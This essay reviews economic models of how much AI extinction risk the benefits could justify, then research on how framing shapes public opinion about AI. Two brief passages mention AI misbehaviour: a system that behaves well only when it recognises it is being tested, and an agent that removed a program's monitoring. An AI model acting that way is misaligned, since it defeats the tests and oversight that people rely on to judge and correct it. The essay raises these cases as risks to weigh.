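Amodei hopes that powerful AI will eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan, but AI capable of that might also kill everyone. Whether to build it depends partly on how large a risk such benefits could justify. Economists and philosophers usually approach this question by calculating *expected value*. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Suppose an operation has a 90 percent chance of giving a patient 20 more years of life and a 10 percent chance of killing them immediately. Its expected value is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18 years, so a patient who would otherwise live for five years does better, on average, by having it.

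Published limits on the acceptable risk of extinction range from well under 1 percent to just under 100 percent. They differ mostly because of different judgements about the value of extra wealth and extra years of life, not because of disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

### What faster growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers AI that would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carry a one-off risk of killing everyone. He counts extinction as worth zero. Using AI is then worthwhile if welfare with AI, multiplied by the chance of survival, is greater than welfare without it. This means

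risk < 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

The limit depends heavily on *risk aversion*, or how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists often write it as gamma. When gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much.

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's average and gamma is 2, a year's well-being is

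7 − 1/c

An average American has a well-being of 6. Becoming ten times richer would raise it to 6.9, and even unlimited wealth could raise it only to 7, whereas extinction would take away all 6. Poorer people have more to gain. Someone who consumes a third of the average has a well-being of 4, so unlimited wealth would raise it by 75 percent, compared with 17 percent for the average American.

To compare whole futures, Jones adds up well-being over time. In his example, 1 percent of people die each year, and he discounts the future by another 1 percent a year after allowing for births. If consumption grows at rate g, total welfare is

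7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

This comes to 350 − 25 = 325 at 2 percent growth and 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 at 10 percent. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. The table shows the highest acceptable risk for other values of gamma and for two other benefits, a halved death rate and immediate unlimited consumption.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
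|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When gamma is 2 or 3, unlimited wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10 percent growth does, because people are already close to the upper limit of well-being. When gamma is 1 or less, there is no upper limit, and unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this second result unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1.

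Longer lives make a much bigger difference. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. When gamma is 2, this would justify an extinction risk of about 26 percent even if AI did nothing for growth. Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but in Jones's calculation an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year at the same level of consumption, apart from the discount for delay. Extra years are also the same kind of thing that extinction takes away, since dying at a given age shortens a person's life equally whether the cause is cancer or AI.

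This reasoning treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree and that counting extinction as worse would lower the limits.

### The comparison with surgery

Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the danger of superintelligence, has since argued for accepting a great deal of risk. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical revolution everyone now alive will die within about a century. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette.

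His simplest calculation counts only years of life. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

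The highest risk of extinction that the benefits could justify is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If success gave people only 20 more years (60 instead of 40), the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67 percent.

The 97 percent figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also considers a discount rate of 3 percent, which makes a year of life a century from now worth about a twentieth of a year now. At that rate, by his formula, 40 years of remaining life expectancy are worth 18.2 years and 1,400 are worth 32.6. Still assuming that AI delivers everything Bostrom hopes for, the highest risk of extinction the benefits could justify falls to 44 percent.

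Bostrom also allows for risk aversion about years of life, using a gamma of 0.26 from research in health economics. This is much lower than the 2 or 3 that Jones uses for consumption, but people may well tire of extra possessions sooner than of extra years. With a gamma of 0.26, and without discounting, someone should accept up to a 40 percent risk of immediate death to double their remaining years, so anyone who would refuse is more cautious than the person in Bostrom's calculations.

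### When to launch

People do not have to choose between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. They can wait while researchers make it safer, as a patient might wait for a better surgeon, although some people will die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, which are 1/40 and 1/1,400 in Bostrom's example. Without discounting, waiting is worthwhile as long as

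yearly fall in x > m₀(1 − x) − m₁

The right-hand side is the loss from waiting. During the year, a person has a chance m₀ of dying and missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − x. The small term m₁ counts the year they live before launch as a gain, measured as a share of 1,400 years.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting for the first year lowers it by 5 percentage points and costs only about 1.2 points, so it is clearly worthwhile. As the risk gets smaller, a tenth of it is a smaller gain, while the cost of waiting rises because the launch that people might miss is more likely to succeed. Bostrom gives a formula for the moment when gain and cost are equal. If r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, launch should come when

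x = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, so people should launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 18.6 percent. About a fifth of the people alive at the start would have died by then, but waiting is still better on average for the whole group because it raises life expectancy at the start from 700 years to about 910.

The best date depends strongly on how fast safety improves. The table applies Bostrom's formula to three rates.

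| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |

Slow progress on safety favours launching advanced AI at once, even at a risk of 50 percent, because people would gain little by waiting. Rapid progress makes a much safer launch possible within a few years. The longest delays are best when safety improves at a moderate rate, or when the initial risk is very high.

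With a 3 percent discount rate, the wait in the 10 percent example grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the centuries people might gain count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, because waiting delays that better life.

### A short pause before deployment

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system ready to deploy. Until then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the finished system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress until the easier problems run out.

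For many combinations of values, Bostrom's calculations favour pausing at this point for some months or a few years. In some cases they also favour reaching it sooner, so that people can benefit from the rapid progress without waiting longer overall. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Tests could make a pause more useful, because developers could decide when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 5 percent or an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the average risk 42.5 percent. Bostrom assumes that a system's probability of failing a test equals its risk. If this system passes, the more dangerous possibility becomes less likely, and the average risk falls to 18 percent. But a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass however dangerous it was, and the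 pause would then give developers false confidence.

Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire. Governments might impose it too early, exempt military projects or create a powerful surveillance system to enforce it. Development might continue in less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast afterwards. A temporary pause might also become permanent, so that people would never get the benefits.

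He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it would end when a competitor caught up. But he puts current leads at only a few months, which may be shorter than the pause his calculations favour. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both could stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their main AI centres were idle. The speed of safety research on a finished system is also a guess. If it were no faster than before, hurrying to finish the system would have gained nothing.

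### How much to pay for safety

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious conclusion than Bostrom. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year with growth of up to 40 percent under AI. In their model, growth this fast requires AI to take over the main decisions, because humans would otherwise decide too slowly and hold the economy back. Even their best outcome is therefore rule by a benevolent AI rather than coexistence.

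With 30 percent growth, a discount rate of 3 percent and a gamma of 1.5, they would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain to come eventually, they would accept it only if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. With a gamma of 1, they would accept an immediate risk of up to 45 percent.

The 0.28 percent limit is so low partly because Growiec and Prettner set today's consumption so high. Their results imply a level about 47,000 times the minimum a person needs to survive. At that level, people already have 99.5 percent of the well-being that unlimited wealth could give them, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. If consumption were set at 50 times the minimum, the limit would be about 9 percent. Their general point that wealth alone justifies little risk holds up better than the exact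 figure.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption society should give up to remove the danger. Using a gamma of 1, which makes people less cautious, they find that society should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. An economy growing at 30 percent would return to its original level of consumption in about seven years, so this is less extreme than it sounds, though those years would still be very hard for people who are already poor.

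Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes a similar argument without relying on such fast growth. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's GDP when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones concludes that large spending to reduce the risk from AI could be justified even for people who care only about themselves.

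How much to spend on safety depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, extinction has a 1 percent chance of happening after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He calculates that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety each year. In July 2025, he presented 10 million simulations with different values, in which the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

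These percentages look too high for Jones's own assumptions. If spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, the benefit is worth only $25,000 per person. Smaller amounts bring slightly more benefit per dollar, but even the first dollar brings less than 50 cents. The calculation seems to treat ten years of spending as if it cost only one year's income.

A modest budget is easier to defend. Spending 1 percent of GDP on safety research for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of the risk if the risk is 1 percent, and less than a hundredth if it is 10 percent. A reduction of that size seems achievable, but Jones lists the effectiveness of such spending as an open question.

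### Whose lives count

Bostrom's calculations take a *person-affecting view*, which counts only what happens to people who already exist. An *impersonal view*, which also counts people who might exist later, can reverse the conclusion. Suppose humanity could otherwise survive for a million years. A delay of 50 years would take away 0.005 percent of that future, so lowering the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would make up for the delay, although most people alive today would die before it ended.

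In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is dismayed that Bostrom sets future people aside, since Bostrom's earlier work helped to establish their importance. Bostrom says openly that he is leaving the impersonal view for later. Häggström considers this a way to avoid responsibility, because it lets Bostrom argue for hurrying and, when challenged, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström adds that if misaligned superintelligence arrives first, nobody will ever write the analysis Bostrom has postponed.

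Bostrom writes in the paper that its results do not by themselves support any particular policy. When other readers raised the same objection, he replied that he would not call the person-affecting view correct, all things considered, but that it could be part of a more complex view. He also pointed out that voters and governments care little about people who might live thousands of years from now, or even about foreigners alive today. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation as one part of an argument. But someone who thinks future people matter would still have reason to reject the paper's broader statements, such as his preference for the surgery comparison, because a patient's death in surgery does not usually prevent all their possible descendants from existing, as human extinction would.

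People can also care about future generations without counting them equally, and even modest concern makes a large difference. In the example where a 50 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, suppose people now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. They could then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 to about 6 percent.

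Giving future people more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. Jones already includes them but discounts their welfare. If AI brings unlimited consumption without longer lives and gamma is 2, giving their welfare more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent. This is because the population grows faster when fewer people die and the birth rate stays the same, and Jones counts the well-being of the additional people. Someone who doubts that a larger population is better in itself has little reason to accept this result.

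### Whether anyone has agreed to the risk

Häggström objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which Häggström thinks may go too far. He instead wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

Häggström also argues that Bostrom measures well-being and largely ignores what people want. He guesses that most people would find it absurd to accept any chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He considers it a kind of paternalism to override them on the grounds that they have misunderstood their own interests. Bostrom does consider that grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might want to hurry for their parents' sake, and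 he expects these effects to roughly cancel out. But he includes only concern for people alive today, which leaves out a wish for humanity to continue.

Averages also obscure conflicts between people's interests. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is about four months for someone who expects to live another 10 years, and about 15 years for someone who expects another 80. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving priority to the worst off would shorten the delay. If a majority chose the date, many of them could die waiting. A ban on superintelligence would also bind everyone, including people who would gladly take the risk. Still, someone who dies of old age during a delay loses a chance at a longer life they were never promised, whereas someone killed by a failed launch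 loses years they could otherwise expect to live.

A few people may decide how much risk to accept for everyone. Growiec and Prettner point out that political leaders and the heads of AI companies seem exceptionally willing to take risks, and may feel that competition forces them to. If their risk aversion (gamma) is 1 and most people's is 2, they could reasonably accept a risk several times larger than most people would, even if everyone agreed about the facts. Asking for consent would at least reveal this difference before anyone acted on it.

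### Whether people would get the years

The largest acceptable risks depend on the promise of much longer lives, for which there is no direct evidence yet. Bostrom's limit falls but stays high even if that promise is unlikely to be met. Suppose success has only a 10 percent chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise leaves them with 40. Their life expectancy after a successful launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, which would still justify a risk of up to 77 percent. Most of that average comes from the small chance of an enormous gain, as often happens when people do not discount the future or allow for risk aversion.

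The average would also be 176 years if one person in ten were certain to get the treatment and the rest got nothing. Nine people in ten would be risking their lives for someone else's benefit. Bostrom suggests that x in his calculations could be treated as the share of people who die at launch. Taken literally, this would make killing 96 percent of people so that the other 4 percent could live for 1,400 years count as an improvement, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 56 years. He does not recommend this, but the example is a good reason not to rely on average life expectancy alone.

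Bostrom observes that misaligned AI would not necessarily kill everyone, so people could accept a higher risk of misalignment than of extinction. But survivors might have no influence, and neither Bostrom nor Jones puts a value on influence. Someone who would refuse to live under even a kind AI ruler should accept less risk than Bostrom's and Jones's formulas suggest.

Superintelligence may also not be the only way to live longer. If less powerful AI or ordinary research produced effective treatments for ageing, far fewer people would die during a delay. If the yearly death rate before launch fell to a tenth of its present level, Bostrom's formula would lengthen the best delay in the 50 percent example from 9.4 to about 32 years, and the risk at launch would fall to 1.7 percent. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a long delay, though he thinks it unlikely to come quickly.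 Medical research is therefore an alternative to superintelligence for saving people alive today, and it adds no comparable danger.

### Waiting when the harm is permanent

The formulas set limits on acceptable risk but don't estimate the actual risk. Carlsmith's estimates and MIRI's fall on opposite sides of many of these limits. Growiec and Prettner say the individual probabilities in their scenarios are rough guesses, and Jones calls the yearly risks in his simplest model "completely made up". In that model, AI brings 10 percent yearly growth for as long as people use it, and gamma is 1. If each year of use carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a total risk of 33 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should not use it at all. Nobody can currently measure the risk precisely enough to tell these two cases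 apart.

Uncertainty like this makes waiting valuable, because people can usually launch later but cannot undo extinction. Suppose success would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 60, and the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 5 percent or 60 percent. The average risk is 32.5 percent, just below Bostrom's limit of 33 percent, so launching now gives a life expectancy of 40.5 years, slightly better than never launching. But if a year of research would reveal the true risk, people could launch only if it was 5 percent. Their life expectancy would then be about 48 years, even after counting those who die during that year. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that similarly finds it can be best to delay a transformative technology if its harms are hard to reverse.

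Delay is also irreversible for those who die during it, and it helps only if people learn something or make AI safer. Bostrom worries that people might keep postponing the launch, each time for reasons that seem good. Someone who wants to wait should say what they expect to learn, how long that should take, and what result would persuade them to go ahead.

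## How risk and benefit framing changes public opinion

Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence. Their consent could depend on how the launch is framed, or which of its features are stressed.

*Equivalence framing* rewords the same information. "A 10 percent chance that everyone dies" and "a 90 percent chance that everyone lives" describe the same odds, but people may react to them differently.

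*Emphasis framing* stresses different facts, all of which may be true. One article could report that AI helped Swedish radiologists find more breast cancers, and another that an OpenAI agent removed a program's monitoring. Someone who read only one would get a one-sided picture of AI, even though neither contained a mistake.

Readers make an error if they change their minds only because the same choice has been reworded. A different emphasis teaches them something, so it may be reasonable for them to change their minds in response.

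### The same odds in different words

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example of equivalence framing. They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and to choose between two programmes against it. Half of the students read the outcomes described as lives saved, and the other half read the same outcomes described as deaths.

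| Wording | Certain outcome | Gamble | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | The programme saves 200 people | A one-third chance of saving all 600, otherwise nobody | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | A one-third chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 do | 22% | 78% |

All four options leave 200 survivors on average. Most students avoided the gamble when the options were described as lives saved, but took it when they were described as deaths. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people and found the same effect at about half the original strength.

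This matters for gambles on extinction because people may be more willing to take a risk that looks like a way to avoid a loss. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to surgery, starting from the certain death of everyone now alive, so the launch looks like a chance of rescue. If it is compared to Russian roulette instead, where the players are healthy and have years ahead of them, it looks like a threat to something they already have. The surgery comparison also reminds people that they will die anyway, so these are not pure equivalence frames. Still, a poll that used only one of them would be poor evidence of how much risk people accept. Pollsters could give each description to a random half of respondents and compare the answers.

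Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested how wording affects a different kind of decision. They analysed the answers of 2,072 Americans who divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent dangers to humanity's survival. Humanity has to survive all three, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one.

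Suppose humanity faces only two dangers, with a 10 percent chance of surviving one and a 60 percent chance of surviving the other. Spending the whole budget on either danger would raise the chance of surviving it by 30 percentage points.

- Spending it all on the worse danger gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent.
- Dividing it equally gives 0.25 × 0.75 = about 19 percent.
- Spending it all on the milder danger gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent.

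Elga and colleagues prove that the best plan starts with the danger that has the lowest ratio s/a, where s is the current chance of surviving the danger and a is how much spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance. Spending a share of the budget on a danger raises its ratio by that share, and money should go to the next danger only once the two ratios are equal. In the example, the ratio is 0.33 for the worse danger and 2 for the milder one. Spending the whole budget on the worse danger would raise its ratio to only 1.33, so it should get all the money.

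Participants rightly gave more money to dangers that it could reduce more. But they gave too little to the dangers humanity was least likely to survive, and spread the money too evenly. In the original experiment, 783 people read how much spending would lower the chance of each disaster. Another 797 read how much spending would raise the chance of avoiding the disaster, and 492 also saw the number by which spending would multiply that chance. The errors persisted in both new versions.

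Elga and colleagues report that the average shares did not differ between versions, but this was guaranteed because each person's three shares always add up to 100 percent. The correlations are more informative. Average answers in the new versions correlated at 0.83 and 0.90 with the original answers. Their correlation with the best plan was only 0.52, compared with 0.74 in the original version, so stressing survival did not help.

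People could make the same mistake about AI. A good outcome may require both that AI systems do not seek power and that no small group uses them to seize it. A government that spent equally on both problems could waste much of its money if one problem were far more likely to end in disaster. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete plans, each with its overall chance of survival, so they don't have to multiply the chances themselves. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with policymakers, who might do better.

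### Warnings about extinction and warnings about present harms

Extinction warnings are a form of emphasis framing, and some critics think they distract people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Except for a control group that read nothing, participants read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news in the style of the *New York Times*. Each group read only about existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. All participants then rated what AI could do, how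 likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000) | June 2024 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
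| AI can cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12* |
| Present harms are likely | 1 to 10 | Not measured | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Present harms would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | Not measured | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines had a modest effect, since a rise of 0.28 is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up by one point. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce the fall. Participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

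This is good evidence that readers can worry about both, but critics also worry that the two compete for attention. A newspaper has one front page and a parliament has limited time, so extinction warnings could still crowd out other subjects in politics without making anyone less concerned about them.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages warning about AI on 1,063 Americans. They work in advocacy and openly want to mobilise the public in favour of regulating AI. Their messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, with three on each subject. Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages in each.

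Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though they came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. These scores are relative, so they don't measure how many people any message would persuade to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the test did not examine them. Three messages are also too few to represent a subject well. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. Better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher.

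The group's own interviews also cast doubt on whether messages about jobs would mobilise people. Participants cared deeply about work but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The strategy also assumes that worries about jobs and children will lead to rules that reduce catastrophic risks too. Sometimes they might, for instance if parents demanded independent testing of AI systems. But a voter who fears unemployment may want retraining or a tax on AI, and neither would make AI less likely to seek power.

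### When people have to choose between safety and innovation

People who worry about AI may still want its benefits. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, relied on government or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each affected people's choices. Before choosing, participants read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or war.

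Proposals aimed at safety won about 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those aimed at innovation. This 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the effect of either other feature. It was largest in Britain, Germany and the United States, smaller in India, and small enough in China that it could have been due to chance.

The balanced introduction makes this better evidence than a poll that mentions only dangers or only benefits. But presenting safety and innovation as alternatives is itself a frame, since a hospital may be more willing to buy AI that it knows is safe. The proposals also did not mention drawbacks, such as waiting ten more years for a cancer treatment in exchange for safer AI, so the experiment shows whether people favor safety or innovation but not how much risk they would accept for a given benefit.

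Participants with high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. If the people who make decisions about AI are similar, they may accept more risk than the public.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, compared people who see AI as a risk with people who see it as an opportunity. They used telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Their method, a *Bayesian network*, is a diagram of which answers help to predict others. If X₁ to Xₙ are the answers, the network calculates the probability of any combination as

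P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The "parents" of an answer are the answers with arrows pointing to it. For example, suppose older people know less about a law only because they are less interested in AI. The network would have arrows from age to interest and from interest to knowledge, but none directly from age to knowledge.

Cremaschi and colleagues found that political ideology shaped the beliefs of people who saw AI as a risk more than those of people who saw it as an opportunity, who reasoned in a more technocratic way. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether respondents thought existing regulation was adequate. The same warning might therefore affect people differently depending on their politics.

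This was a survey rather than an experiment, so it did not measure a framing effect. The network cannot show that persuading someone to see AI as an opportunity would change how they reason. The researchers also ruled out some arrows in advance, such as one from opinions about AI to political preference. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between left-right ideology and support for regulating AI in their seven countries. Politics may therefore matter only in some countries, or may affect how alarmed people are more than what they want governments to do.

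### How question wording moves the polls

American polls show more worry than enthusiasm about AI, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that used random samples. The table combines two of them with a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

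| Poll in 2026 | Question | Negative answer | Middle answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| AP-NORC, September | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's poll but by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Nearly all of this difference comes from the share of positive answers, so AI may be expected to do more good than harm by many people who say they are equally concerned and excited. The polls also measure different things, since someone can feel anxious about AI and still think it will be useful.

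The order of the answers can also matter, because some people tend to choose the first one. Pew Research Center (2026) therefore varies whether "more excited than concerned" or "more concerned than excited" comes first, and always puts the middle answer last.

People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting to stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll chose "too fast". In the same month, *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped, and were optimistic about scientific advances.

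AP-NORC also asked what the government should treat as important. About eight in ten respondents said keeping AI under human control, about half said promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents could call everything important, so these answers show priorities less clearly than the choices in Lundgren and Tallberg's study do.

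In September, 38 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably true, but because the question said "potentially", someone who put the chance at 2 percent could reasonably be very concerned. The result is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider existential harm less likely than other harms. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) also found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

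People in other countries are often less worried about AI than Americans are. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16 percent in South Korea. IT-Online reports medians across all 25 countries of 34 percent more concerned, 42 percent equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent more excited.

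Pew's newer survey of 37 countries, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), found that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. This fits Jones's calculation that poorer people have more to gain from faster growth, although people in richer countries may also have heard more about the dangers. A majority of Americans would therefore be a poor substitute for the worldwide majority whose consent Häggström wants.

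### Whether the effects last and change behaviour

None of these framing experiments tested whether the effects last. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions in the same session in which people read the headlines, and Elga and colleagues, Trippenbach and colleagues, and Lundgren and Tallberg questioned each participant only once. Research on election advertising gives some reason to expect short-lived effects. In a Texas experiment reported in 2011 by the political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues, television advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences at first, but most of the effect disappeared within a week or two.

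Repeated messages may have longer-lasting effects than a single set of headlines. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Warnings about extinction became much more prominent in 2023, but people had also just started using ChatGPT and reading about its effects on jobs and schools. These figures show that concern can last for years, but they don't show that extinction warnings caused the increase.

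A stable average can also hide changes within groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress, so they may have heard different messages or trusted different people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

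There is even less evidence about behaviour. Elga and colleagues used hypothetical money, and Lundgren and Tallberg used hypothetical laws. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act, but did not check whether anyone did. Hoes and Gilardi gave participants a petition for responsible AI development, but their published results cover only beliefs.

Internet searches measure behavior rather than stated opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite prominent public warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The timing suggests that a story about one victim can prompt more people to look for political solutions than a warning about human extinction. But searching takes much less effort than voting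 or protesting, and news coverage of regulation may have prompted some of the searches.

Worry does not necessarily stop people from using AI. Quinnipiac's March poll found that Americans were using it more even as their views of it became more negative. People can consistently do both, since one person's refusal to use a chatbot would hardly affect how companies develop AI. Sales figures are therefore poor evidence of public consent.

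### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

If framing explained most of the disagreement about AI, clearer wording might resolve it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined what prominent speakers said about AI in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They used several language models to break each argument into premises, including unstated ones, and then to find the premises where optimists' and pessimists' arguments first diverged.

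The comparison covered 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. If every kind of premise were equally controversial, each would cause disagreement about as often as it appears in the arguments.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes: how one thing leads to another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts: what will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
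| Facts: what is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values: what is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

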